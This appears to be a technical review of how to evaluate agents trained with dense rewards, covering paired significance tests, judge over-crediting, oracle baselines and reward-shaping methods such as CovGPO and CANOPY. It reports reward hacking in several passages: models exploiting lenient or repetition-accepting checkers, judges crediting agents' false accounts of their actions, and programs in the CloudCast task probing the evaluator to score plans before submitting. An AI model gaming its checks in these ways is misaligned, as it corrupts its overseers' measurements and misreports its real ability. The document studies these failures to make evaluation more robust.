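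Singh and colleagues always used the first evaluation after the token budget ran out. They also wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study, but kept these plans in their own files, so readers have to trust the file dates. A result at a fixed endpoint can still be lucky. Another version of the reward based on a learned predictor finished a statistically significant 0.7 points ahead, but its average lead over all evaluations was 0.0. The whole curve is therefore worth publishing as well.

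### Tasks gained and lost

Suppose an agent attempts 200 held-out tasks once before training and once after it, with these results:

| | Solved after training | Failed after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved before training** | 76 | 24 |
| **Failed before training** | 30 | 70 |

Average success rises from 50% to 53%. McNemar's test, which Che and colleagues used to compare household agents, ignores the 146 tasks with the same result both times. With b tasks gained and c lost, its exact two-sided p-value is

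p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c

Suppose that, on a set of 200 tasks, an updated agent solves 30 that it previously failed and fails 24 that it previously solved. Average success rises by three points. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur half the time (p = 0.50), so the rise is not reliable evidence of improvement. With 54 changed tasks, p falls below 0.05 only when the split reaches 35 to 19, a rise of eight points. If the agent had instead gained six tasks and lost none, average success would have risen by the same three points, but p would be 0.03.

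An approximate 95% interval for the change runs from −4 to +10 points, so training may still have had an effect. The 54 tasks whose results changed didn't necessarily become easier or harder. An agent with a 16% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and an 84% chance in the other half would get a different result on about 54 of 200 tasks if it tried them all again. Running the untrained agent twice shows how many results to expect to change without training. With k attempts per task, a designer can fill in the same table using tasks solved at least once, which shows the change in coverage.

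Newly solved tasks may also reflect a change that has little to do with problem-solving. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models trained on outcome rewards with the models they started from. All of them write long chains of reasoning, and an answer that exceeds the token limit counts as a failure. If a model finishes a share f of its answers and a share a of those are correct, its success rate is f × a, and the change splits exactly into two parts:

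change in success = (change in f) × (a after training) + (f before training) × (change in a).

For example, a model might finish 60% of its answers before training and 85% after, with 80% of the finished answers correct both times. Its overall share of correct answers would rise from 48% to 68%, even though it reasons no more accurately.

Finishing within the token limit accounted for 82% of the changes Yang measured at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. On problems where training had helped models finish within 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the original ones 44%. Given 64,000 tokens, the original models reached 80%. When the original models already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from being right more often. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) also found that, for one of its two base models, gains tended to be larger on problems where the model had often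 failed to give a final answer.

Very little of the improvement came from problems that the original model could not solve. Yang counted problems that one model solved and the other got wrong in all eight attempts, and subtracted the losses from the gains. These problems added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5%, or about five, still counted as newly solved after Yang sampled more attempts or read the solutions. Eight attempts are too few to establish that a model can't solve a problem, so tasks that appear newly solved need a second test.

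### Checkers and judges that make mistakes

All these comparisons assume that success is measured correctly. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the default answer checker looked for a boxed final answer but accepted the last number in the text if there was no box. Some models gradually stopped boxing their answers. In one study, up to 49 of 408 evaluations scored more than 10 points higher with this lenient checker than with a strict one. This happened with and without the method under test, so it could bias a comparison either way. Using the strict checker as the reward eliminated the problem in all 2,196 evaluations without reducing accuracy.

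When no program can check a result, designers often ask another language model to judge it. These judges tend to credit failed attempts that look successful. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes a judge that accepted a web agent's mistaken account of its own actions, and another that reported a purchase the agent never completed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell real successes from false ones in customer service tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. However, Zhao and colleagues cite work by Gabor and colleagues in which judges detected reward hacking more reliably than held-out tests did.

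Better instructions may help a judge avoid crediting failed attempts, but the evidence is weak. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, developed a judge's instructions from attempts with known outcomes. They report that this judge credited failed attempts "roughly half as often" as a standard judge, but the rates they give, 0.115 and 0.173, are a reduction of only a third and fit 6 and 9 attempts out of 52. The two judges disagreed on three attempts, and the new one was right each time. McNemar's test gave p = 0.248, and with only three disagreements the exact version cannot give a p-value below 0.25.

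If a judge's error rates stay constant and it accepts successes more often than failures, the judged success rate moves in the same direction as the true rate. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones. If an agent's true success rate drops from 50% to 47%, the judged rate drops from 55.0% to 52.9%, which is a smaller decline than the true one. But if the judge accepts 25% of the agent's failed attempts after the change, the judged rate rises to 55.6%.

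In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) compared three judges' verdicts on coding agents' software repairs with the results of running the tests, using 250 tasks. The judges accepted a higher proportion of failed repairs from more capable agents, even on the same tasks. In a follow-up with eight agent configurations, the average rank correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.94. In 8 of 60 comparisons between versions of an agent, the judge's verdicts indicated a clear upgrade that the test results could not confirm. On customer service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a habit that the official reward ignores.

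Even a judge that treats both versions alike can reverse a result if some tasks are harder to judge than others. Let J be the share of successes the judge accepts minus the share of failures it accepts. Li shows that the expected judged change over N tasks is

(tasks gained × J on those tasks − tasks lost × J on those tasks) / N.

In the example with 30 tasks gained and 24 lost, suppose J is 0.5 on the gained tasks and 0.8 on the lost ones. The judged change is then (15 − 19.2)/200, so performance falls by 2.1 points instead of rising by 3.

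Li recommends checking a sample of both agents' current attempts at the same tasks against a reliable standard. Adding the judge's verdicts to such a sample of 80 tasks made the confidence interval only 5% narrower, so the judge replaced very little of the checking. Correcting the new agent's score using the judge's errors on the old agent increased the average error of a comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5 in Li's data. The correction divides by the old value of J, which is less than 1, so it magnifies any part of the error that differs between versions.

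## What does an oracle baseline show?

Comparisons with an untrained agent and a placebo run can show that a dense reward improved an agent, but not how much improvement was possible. If success rises from 20% to 32%, the agent may have learned nearly everything it could have, or less than a third of it. To find out, designers need an oracle baseline, which is a system that has the true objective or correct answer that the trained agent lacks.

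Researchers use the word "oracle" for at least four kinds of system:

| Oracle | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| An agent trained on the true reward | How much success did the designers lose by training on the proxy? |
| A planner that has the solution | How far did a failed attempt get, and does the proxy rise with real progress? |
| A selector that always picks the best of several attempts | How much do users lose because the system picks the wrong attempt? |
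| A trusted "gold" scorer | When does a higher proxy score stop meaning better work? |

A selector chooses only among attempts the agent has already made, so it can't show whether another reward would have produced better attempts.

### The share of the gap recovered

An agent trained on the true reward gives the most direct measure of what a proxy costs. Designers train it from the same starting model with the same compute, then test the starting agent and both trained agents on the same held-out tasks. The share of the gap recovered is

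(proxy − start) / (oracle − start),

where each term is an agent's success rate. If the starting agent solves 20% of the tasks, the proxy-trained agent 32% and the oracle-trained agent 60%, the proxy recovered 12 of a possible 40 points, or 30%.

This number doesn't show which tasks the proxy-trained agent missed. On 200 held-out tasks, the two trained agents might compare like this:

| | Oracle-trained agent solves | Oracle-trained agent fails |
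|---|---|---|
| **Proxy-trained agent solves** | 50 | 14 |
| **Proxy-trained agent fails** | 70 | 66 |

Suppose the 40 tasks that the starting agent solved are all among the 50 that both trained agents solve. Then the 70 tasks that only the oracle-trained agent solves are discoveries that the proxy-trained agent missed, although they were possible with the same model and amount of training. These tasks can also help the designer find the fault in the proxy. If most of them were booking forms that accept dates only from a calendar, the designer would check whether the proxy had favoured typing. Another proxy could also recover 30% but miss only 56 tasks, if its agent solved 64 tasks and the oracle-trained agent solved all of those too.

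The proxy-trained agent solves 14 tasks that the oracle-trained agent doesn't, so the oracle-trained agent's results aren't an upper limit on what the model can learn. Together, the two agents solve 134 tasks. Training on a correct reward can also reduce task coverage, so a fuller list of solvable tasks would include every task that the untrained model solves within many attempts. Some of the differences between the two agents will be due to luck, and a second oracle-trained agent with a different random seed shows how many to expect.

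The share can exceed 100%. The worst-step reward of Cheng and colleagues raised their mathematics model's average accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with 8.8 for verified answers, so it recovered 111% of the gap. This is possible because, with a good dense reward, the agent can also learn from groups in which every attempt fails.

### When the gap is small

The formula divides by the oracle's gain, so a small gain makes the result unreliable. Wu and colleagues' placebo experiments provide all three scores, with the model trained on correct rewards as the oracle.

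| Model and test | Placebo | Start | After placebo | After correct reward | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SynLogic (logic puzzles) | random | 1.5% | 10.2% | 42.6% | 21% |
| Qwen, BBH (multi-step reasoning) | random | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% | −71% |
| Llama, Counterfactual (reasoning from false premises) | random | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.8% | 33% |
| Llama, BBEH (a harder version of BBH) | incorrect | 4.1% | 3.8% | 4.3% | −150% |

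The oracle gained 41 and 17.5 points in the first two rows, which is enough to make the shares informative. Random rewards gave Qwen about a fifth of the possible gain on logic puzzles and made it much worse at multi-step reasoning.

The 33% in the third row is based on only a few answers, so it is not clearly better than the 21% in the first. The percentages fit a test of 250 questions, which means the oracle gained six correct answers and the placebo two. The last row has the worst share in the table, though the loss was only 0.3 points. If the oracle in that row had scored 4.2% instead of 4.3%, the share would have been −300%.

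A one-point error in the proxy-trained agent's score moves the share by 2.5 percentage points when the gap between the oracle and the starting agent is 40 points, and by 25 when the gap is four. If the oracle gains nothing, the share is undefined. Designers should publish the three raw scores, and add the share only if the gap is much larger than the noise. A small gap is still a useful result, because even the true reward barely helped. The training method or the model may be at fault, or the starting agent may already be close to the maximum score.

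### Gold models

When human judgement is the true objective, having people score every checkpoint is slow and expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human judges. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which of two answers the gold model scored higher. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with both models. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

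They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- d(α − βd) when the system picks the best of n answers by proxy score;
- d(α − β ln d) when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the early gain steeper, and a larger β makes the proxy's errors outweigh the gain sooner. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Because the constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, the researchers could predict roughly how far they could optimise against a larger proxy before the curve turned down.

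For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n if no two answers have the same score. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain in gold score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, 1.00 for the best of 150 and 0.95 for the best of 1,000. Going from 150 to 1,000 answers raises the chosen answer's proxy score but slightly lowers its gold score on average.

These curves summarise experiments. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the gap between training on a proxy and training on the gold reward. They assume the same kind of best possible policy as in the earlier example of a text generator with three answers, which multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(λ × reward). After training on a proxy r̃, the gain in the gold reward r* is

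Cov(r*, exp(λr̃) / E[exp(λr̃)]),

where the covariance and the average E are over the starting model's answers. With r* in place of r̃, the same formula gives the gain from training on the gold reward. A designer who can score a sample of the starting model's answers with both scorers can therefore estimate the share of the gap recovered before training anything.

In the three-answer example, average quality starts at 0.743. Applying the formula to it gives:

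| λ | Quality after training on the proxy | Quality after training on quality itself | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.857 | 0.899 | 73% |
| 100 | 0.784 | 0.900 | 26% |
| 300 | 0.429 | 0.900 | −200% |

Every row uses the same proxy, so the share depends on the amount of optimisation as well as on the proxy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that the loss grows because the proxy's error enters through exp(λ × error). They also prove that, for a fixed λ and bounded rewards, the loss is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the gold reward times the typical size of the error. The standard deviation and the error size are both taken over the starting model's answers.

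This bound supports the common practice of averaging several reward models. If their errors are independent and average to zero, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so four models halve it. The proof doesn't cover errors that all the models share. If every model scores long answers too highly, the average does too. The paper leaves such systematic errors to future work.

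Estimates from samples can also miss rare exploits. In the experiments, fewer than a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough for a stable estimate of the gain, but more were needed when the penalty was weak. An exploit that the starting model produces once in 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, though strong training could still make it common.

Real training can also fall well short of the best possible policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods with the highest reward attainable at each distance from the starting model, on two tasks: summarising posts and giving safe replies. Picking the best of n answers came close to this limit, while GRPO and PPO stayed far below it. They used the same reward for training and scoring, so the shortfall comes from the training algorithm, not a faulty proxy. An agent trained on the true reward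 with GRPO would fall short for the same reason, which is another reason not to treat its score as a ceiling.

A gold model is itself a learned model, so these experiments measure how far a proxy departs from another model, not from what people want.

### Picking the best attempt

An oracle selector shows whether the agent never produced a good attempt or produced one but the system delivered a worse one. On pass-or-fail tasks, the selector's success rate with k attempts is pass@k.

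*Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline for office work such as reconciling spreadsheets, where no program can fully check the result. The system writes checks for each task, tests them on deliberately flawed examples and then freezes them. In each of three rounds, a language model produces three candidates: one from the task description alone, one revised with the help of the checks, and one guided by a suggested method. A panel of models then picks a candidate using the files and the check results. The oracle instead picks the candidate with the highest benchmark score.

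| Which candidate the system delivers | WorkBuddy Bench Office (50 tasks) | Claw-Eval (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| A random one | 80.38 | 89.11 |
| Always the revised one | 81.10 | 90.97 |
| Reward Engine's choice | 82.21 | 91.47 |
| The oracle's choice | 87.50 | 95.10 |
| Share of the gap recovered by Reward Engine | 25.76% | 39.40% |

The gains over a random choice, 1.83 and 2.36 points, have confidence intervals that exclude zero. But always delivering the revised candidate already recovers 10% and 31% of the gap, and Reward Engine's lead over that simple rule could be due to chance on both benchmarks. On Claw-Eval, the rule found the best candidate more often than Reward Engine did (206 times out of 312, against 183), but it lost more points when it missed.

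Feng and colleagues also report that the checks agree with the benchmark's ranking on 82.33% and 80.53% of pairs of candidates. These figures are much higher than the 26% or 39% of the gap recovered, but they measure something different. The checks agree with the benchmark on a pair if they don't reverse its order, so ties count as agreement. A set of checks that gave every candidate the same score would have 100% agreement and be useless for choosing. The measure also gives a pair that differs by one point the same weight as a pair that differs by 40. It ranks candidates by the share of checks they pass, whereas the panel made the actual choices.

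The oracle's score is probably somewhat too high, because the oracle picks the highest of three scores that depend partly on a language model's judgement. If three candidates were equally good and the grader's errors had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about 2.5 points above the average. No real selector could recover that part of the gap. The share of the gap recovered also doesn't account for the compute used to make the candidates and the checks, and Feng and colleagues did not compare their system with simpler sampling at equal compute.

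The result is about choosing among attempts, since the experiment involved no training. It doesn't show what would happen if an agent were trained on these checks and learned to exploit them.

### Measuring progress with a planner

A planner that has the solution can grade failed attempts. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, used one to examine a dense reward for all-fail groups. The reward is based on observation coverage, the share of steps that lead to an observation the agent hasn't yet seen in that attempt. If five of ten steps do so, the attempt scores 0.5. (This is unrelated to task coverage.)

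The household simulation ALFWorld has a planner that breaks each task into subgoals. Yang and colleagues sampled 1,280 groups of eight attempts from an agent at five points in its training. Every attempt failed in 358 groups, and in 229 of those the attempts reached different numbers of subgoals. For each of these 229 groups, they calculated the rank correlation between observation coverage and progress through the subgoals, then averaged the correlations. They compared attempts within groups because GRPO does the same.

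| Comparison | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observation coverage and subgoal progress | 0.176 | 0.094 to 0.252 |
| The same, after controls | 0.052 | −0.032 to 0.136 |
| Observation coverage and steps that match the planner's route | −0.023 | −0.103 to 0.052 |

The controls are how often the observation changed at all and how many different actions the agent tried. An agent that tries more actions tends to see more and get further. With these controls, there is little evidence that new observations themselves indicate progress. The third comparison is stricter because it gives an attempt credit only until it first leaves the planner's route, even though a task can have several good routes.

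A second test did not use the planner. From each of 246 all-fail groups, the researchers took the attempts with the highest and lowest observation coverage and let the agent continue both for 25 more steps. The agent then completed the task in 11 of the high-coverage attempts and 8 of the low-coverage ones. The difference is 1.2 percentage points, with an interval from −2.0 to +4.5, so the test can't rule out either a modest advantage or a small disadvantage from high coverage.

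Yet when Yang and colleagues added this reward to GiGPO for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, success on held-out household tasks rose from 86.7% to 92.2%. They describe observation coverage as a guide to exploration, not a measure of how close an attempt came to success. We can therefore use a planner to see what a dense reward measures, but we have to measure success on held-out tasks to know whether training on it works.

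### Errors and leaks

An oracle's accuracy depends on its checker, but some checker errors have little effect on the share of the gap recovered. If faulty tests reject a tenth of all correct solutions at random, success rates of 20%, 32% and 60% become 18%, 28.8% and 54%, and the share is still 30%.

Errors that an agent can exploit are worse. Suppose the checker accepts one kind of wrong solution on 20 of the 66 tasks that neither agent can solve, and the oracle-trained agent learns to produce it. Its success rate appears to be 70%, the proxy's share drops to 24%, and the list of missed discoveries grows from 70 to 90, but the 20 new ones are false. Cheng and colleagues saw an agent exploit their checker in this way when the checker began to accept highly repetitive answers. Designers can reduce the risk by scoring both agents with tests that neither trained on.

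A single grading error can also distort results on a small benchmark. Feng and colleagues found that the grader had malfunctioned on one office task. They compared Reward Engine with a baseline model that worked from the task description alone. Reward Engine's estimated gain was 1.16 points with all 50 tasks and 1.89 points without the misgraded one, though both intervals include zero.

An oracle baseline also requires that the agent can't access the oracle. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, had language models repeatedly rewrite programs to improve their scores. In one task, CloudCast, the program has to plan cheap data transfers between cloud providers. Some programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash instead searched the running software for functions with names such as "sim", "eval" or "runner", so they could score many possible plans and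 submit the best one. A program that succeeds at this becomes an oracle selector, and its score no longer shows how well it can plan with the information in the task.

The score in CloudCast is 1/(1 + cost in dollars). The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, a cost of about $99, while programs that exploited the evaluator typically scored above 0.015, a cost below $66. Sakarvadia and colleagues discovered the exploits by reading the programs, then discarded every result above 0.015. This filter is simple, but it would miss an exploit with a modest score and discard a real breakthrough. Running the evaluator in a separate process that the program can't access would address the cause.

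## When does dense feedback help, and what can replace it?

Designers who have the correct answers can use them as a baseline and also to score an agent's attempts during training, as long as the agent never sees the answers. In 2026, two research teams rewarded progress they could verify against such hidden information, and their agents solved more held-out tasks.

### Scoring attempts against a reference solution

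*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems that the model had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. An outcome reward gives almost no gradient on such problems.

The researchers had a written solution to each problem, but training the model to imitate these solutions cut its average success on the AIME 2025 competition from 46.5% to 6.0%. So they gave the solutions to a judge, a copy of the same untrained model, and showed the agent only the problem. The judge compared each attempt with the reference solution and gave it a score from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. They told the judge to verify rather than solve, and to give no credit for steps that the attempt left out.

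One version of the method gives GRPO this score for the whole attempt. Another scores the attempt again after each section and credits the section with the change. The opening section has no earlier score, so its credit is its own score minus the final one, which makes the credits in an attempt add up to zero. If the scores are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the sections get −0.75, +0.25 and +0.5. This prevents an agent from gaining reward by writing only a promising introduction, as the models of Cheng and colleagues did when trained on summed step scores. However, it also penalises the opening of a solution that goes on to succeed.

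The table shows pass@1 and then pass@16 on held-out problems after this training.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5%, 72.3% | 51.5%, 80.3% | 40.6%, 68.4% | 31.4%, 52.7% |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 48.7%, 76.4% | 51.4%, 77.6% | 41.7%, 67.6% | 34.4%, 54.6% |
| Dense score for the whole attempt | 50.5%, 77.3% | 57.5%, 81.0% | 44.2%, 69.8% | 33.6%, 55.7% |
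| Dense score for each section | 51.8%, 74.3% | 57.5%, 81.1% | 45.2%, 71.5% | 32.0%, 54.3% |

Both dense versions raised both measures on all four tests, while outcome-only GRPO lost coverage on two. But the gains in coverage are small. The largest, 4.9 points on AIME 2025, is about one and a half problems out of 30. The training problems give better evidence of task discovery. The agent with section-by-section scores was the fastest to start solving problems it had always failed, and outcome-only GRPO was the slowest.

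Xiang and colleagues then trained every model for another 500 steps on the outcome reward alone. The model that had started with dense scores for whole attempts finished 2.6 to 6.2 points ahead of the one trained on outcomes throughout. The dense runs needed a judge to read every attempt, so a comparison at equal compute would be less favourable to them.

Judges of several sizes scored the same attempts with the correct solution, with no solution, and with the solution to another problem. This tested how much the judges depend on the reference solution. For mathematics, the table shows the average of two error rates, the share of wrong attempts that scored high and the share of correct attempts that scored low. Guessing would give 50%.

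| Judge size (parameters) | Right reference | No reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 48.6% | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 billion | 17.8% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| 8 billion | 18.8% | 36.0% | 52.6% |
| 14 billion | 18.2% | 38.5% | 50.2% |

A 4-billion-parameter judge with the right reference is far more accurate than a judge over three times its size without that reference. But these error rates measure how well a judge separates correct attempts from wrong ones. On the hardest problems nearly all attempts are wrong, so the judge has to rank the failures, and the error rates don't measure how well it does that.

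Programming was the exception. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the dense score raised average success on LiveCodeBench from 36.5% to 41.9%, while an outcome reward from running the code raised it to 55.0%. The reference made no difference to the judge's accuracy on programming. Many correct programs look nothing like the reference, and a half-finished program may not run. On mathematics, the dense score beat the outcome reward by six points in average success (31.0% against 24.9%) but by only about one point in pass@16 (53.8% against 52.6%).

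### Verified progress on websites

Tasks on a website often have many valid routes, so a single reference solution is of limited use, but designers who built the website can check its database instead. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* describes a policy with fewer than 10 million parameters that trained on generated websites. It earned 1 for completing a task and up to 0.5 for verified progress. A penalty of 0.01 per step was more than enough to keep it from gaining net reward by making and undoing the same progress. On websites not used in training, it completed 58.7% of tasks, compared with 42.6% after training on the completion reward alone. The dense reward also added between 3.9 and 6.9 points on three established benchmarks, although the confidence intervals overlap on WebArena, where the gain was smallest.

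Repairing the websites mattered more than the dense reward. Language models had generated the sites, and at first only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. On one shopping site, the "Add to cart" button changed the visible page but left the cart in the database empty. Automatic checks and repairs raised the feasible share to 94.8%. When the researchers removed only the feasibility check, success dropped to 38.5%, lower than when they removed only the dense reward.

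The paper also compares three ways of scoring progress, using attempts by partly trained agents. A surface score counts visible changes such as clicks and edits. A language-model judge rates progress from the rendered pages. The verified score is the weighted share of required conditions that hold in the website's actual state, including its database. These are the main measures of how well a score agrees with success:

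- *Calibration*: of the attempts that end with a score of 0.7, about 70% should succeed. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and success rate.
- *AUROC*: the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure.
- *High-progress failure rate*: the share of attempts that fail among those that end with a score above 0.8, or Pr(failure | score > 0.8).

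The high-progress failure rate matters most for training, because training moves the agent towards high scores. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attempts score low and fail, and 60 of the 100 attempts that score above 0.8 succeed. The AUROC is high, at about 0.98, even though 40% of the high-scoring attempts fail. With a perfectly calibrated score, this rate would be below 20%.

The verified score was almost perfectly calibrated. About 70% of attempts that scored 0.7 succeeded, and its high-progress failure rate was much lower than that of the surface score or the judge. Many attempts received high surface scores for clicking and typing without meeting the task's conditions. The judge did better than the surface score but overrated attempts where the page looked right and a hidden database field was wrong.

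Good calibration is odd for this score because the paper defines each condition as necessary for the task. If every condition had to hold at the end of an attempt, no attempt that scored 0.7 could succeed. Some conditions must therefore be optional or stop holding before the end, as when a form disappears after submission. The comparison also covers only the scores, not agents trained on them. Calibration can change as the agent does, so designers have to measure it again during training.

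In both projects, the agent gets credit only for progress confirmed by a reference solution or a database, neither of which it can see or edit. Both projects also give the true objective more weight than intermediate progress. Xiang and colleagues finish with outcome-only training, and the website reward for completion is twice the total reward for all the progress before it.

### More attempts with the outcome reward

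If the difficulty is that all attempts in a group fail, a designer can leave the reward alone and make the group bigger. In the formula for the chance of a mixed group (one with both successes and failures), 1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ, the term pⁿ is negligible when p is small. The group size that gives a mixed group with probability τ is therefore about

n = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p).

| Success rate p | Mixed groups, n = 8 | Mixed groups, n = 32 | Group size for 80% mixed |
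|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% | 8 |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 32 |
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 161 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 1,609 |

Larger groups also make the updates steadier. At a 5% success rate, 83% of mixed groups of eight contain just one success, and that attempt determines nearly the whole update. Among mixed groups of 32, 40% contain just one success. But the group size needed to get a success grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the success rate, and no group is large enough if p is zero.

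Pu and colleagues based the CANOPY training method on this calculation. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated everyday apps. The reward was 1 if all of a task's tests passed and 0 otherwise. CANOPY uses 32 attempts per task, makes one update per batch and adds a small penalty for moving away from the original model. The table shows average success over four attempts and the share of tasks solved at least once in those attempts. The harder test includes apps that the model hadn't trained on.

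| Model | Normal test, average | Normal test, at least once | Harder test, average | Harder test, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.4% | 58.9% | 19.7% | 37.7% |
| Trained | 83.2% | 93.5% | 66.1% | 82.5% |

The model topped AppWorld's public leaderboard in February 2026. Pu and colleagues conclude that training added abilities that resampling the original model can't reach, because one attempt by the trained model succeeds more often than the best of four by the untrained one. Four attempts are too few to support that conclusion, since untrained models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

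An otherwise identical run that rewarded the share of tests passed scored 77.7% on the normal test, compared with 79.5% for the sparse reward. Both scores use a shorter turn limit than those in the table. Each reward had only one training run, and Pu and colleagues treat the 1.8-point gap as suggestive. With 32 attempts per task, the dense reward seems to have been unnecessary and to have done little harm.

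Cutting the group size to eight lowered the score by 16.4 points, to 63.1%. That run also had a quarter of the attempts, so the drop reflects both fewer mixed groups and less training data. Leaving out the hardest tasks lowered the score by 6.0 points, although earlier work with small groups had found those tasks harmful.

The main run used 259,200 attempts (90 steps of 90 tasks, with 32 attempts per task), 3.47 billion tokens and about 2,690 GPU-hours. A run of this size would be hard to repeat where each attempt takes hours. AppWorld was also a favourable case, because the untrained model solved about a quarter to a third of the normal test tasks per attempt, depending on the turn limit. During training, groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten steps.

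As with the generated websites, a faulty environment hurt performance as much as a poor training method. Server crashes were counting as failed attempts and corrupting other episodes, and runs levelled off near 47%. After Pu and colleagues fixed both problems, comparable runs reached 73–74%.

The same approach raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, from 31.3% to 47.9%. The reward there was not purely sparse, because an attempt that crashed, ran out of time or produced no usable patch earned −0.2, while a patch that failed the tests earned 0. The agent could therefore still learn to submit a testable patch from a group of attempts in which none succeeded.

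Neither Pu and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues compared the two remedies directly. Pu and colleagues didn't try the dense reward with groups of eight, where it could have helped most, and Xiang and colleagues used groups of ten. Some of their "unsolvable" problems may have been solvable with larger groups. A problem with a 4.6% success rate has a 5% chance of producing 64 failures in a row, but 78% of groups of 32 attempts at it would contain at least one success.

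### A bonus only when every attempt fails

If larger groups cost too much and nothing can verify progress, a designer can reward exploration, but only where the outcome reward gives no direction. Yang and colleagues do this with observation coverage, the share of an attempt's steps that reveal something new. Their method, CovGPO, computes the advantage of attempt i as

0.3 × (Pᵢ − mean(P)) / std(P), if every attempt scores 0 and the values of P differ enough,

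where P is observation coverage. Every other group gets its ordinary advantage. The factor of 0.3 comes after the division, so it does limit the bonus, unlike the coefficient in Wang's experiments, which cancelled out. In a group of eight, the bonus can give an attempt an advantage of at most 0.79, while a lone success gets 2.65.

They added the bonus to three training algorithms and measured success on held-out tasks, mostly over three training runs. HGPO, like GiGPO, also compares individual steps.

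| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld, without and with the bonus | WebShop, without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 72.8%, 74.5% | 56.8%, 60.9% |
| 1.5 billion, GiGPO | 86.7%, 92.2% | 65.0%, 72.4% |
| 1.5 billion, HGPO | 92.8%, 95.7% | 71.5%, 75.7% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 77.6%, 79.7% | 66.1%, 68.2% |
| 7 billion, GiGPO | 90.8%, 92.5% | 72.8%, 76.2% |
| 7 billion, HGPO | 95.4%, 95.7% | 78.5%, 79.7% |

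All twelve comparisons favour the bonus, though several of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs. Success can also fall on some types of task even when the average rises. With GRPO and the smaller model, success rose from 59.7% to 83.2% on tasks that involve cooling an object, but fell from 84.5% to 74.8% on cleaning tasks and from 78.2% to 69.6% on heating tasks. These figures vary a lot between runs, but they don't show a general improvement across task types.

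Restricting the bonus to failed groups mattered most for the weakest algorithm. With GRPO on ALFWorld, giving the bonus in every group lowered the success rate to 68.3%, from 72.8% with no bonus. An agent often encounters fewer new things in a short successful attempt than in a long failed one, so an unrestricted bonus competes with the task reward.

Placebo runs suggest that the information in the bonus matters too. With GiGPO, shuffling the coverage scores among failed attempts gave 78.1% and random scores gave 83.6%, both below the 86.7% without a bonus. The size of the bonus also made a large difference. A factor of 0.1 gave 94.5%, 0.3 gave 92.2%, 0.5 gave 78.3% and 0.7 gave 83.6%. Yang and colleagues call 0.3 a robust default, but raising the factor to 0.5 gave a result about eight points below using no bonus.

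The bonus can also favour quick failures. Because P is a share of steps, a shopping agent that opens three new pages and buys the wrong product scores 1, while one that finds ten new pages in 15 steps scores 0.67.

In the same experiments, collecting more attempts until the rewards in a group differed worked better than adding the bonus to GRPO. On ALFWorld, this resampling reached 84.9% with the smaller model and 90.4% with the larger one, compared with 74.5% and 79.7% for GRPO with the bonus. Training with resampling took 10.5 and 43.6 hours, respectively, while the bonus needs no extra attempts. GiGPO with the bonus did better than resampling with both models, so assigning credit to steps more effectively may help more than resampling or the bonus.

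### Letting success decide how much a bonus counts

Two older methods adjust the influence of a bonus during training. EIPO, which Eric Chen, Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues introduced in 2022 and tested on Atari games, treats the bonus as secondary. The agent maximises task reward plus exploration bonus, on the condition that it earns as much task reward as the best policy for the task reward alone. To approximate this condition, the algorithm trains another policy without the bonus and sets the agent's objective to

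(1 + α) × task return + bonus return.

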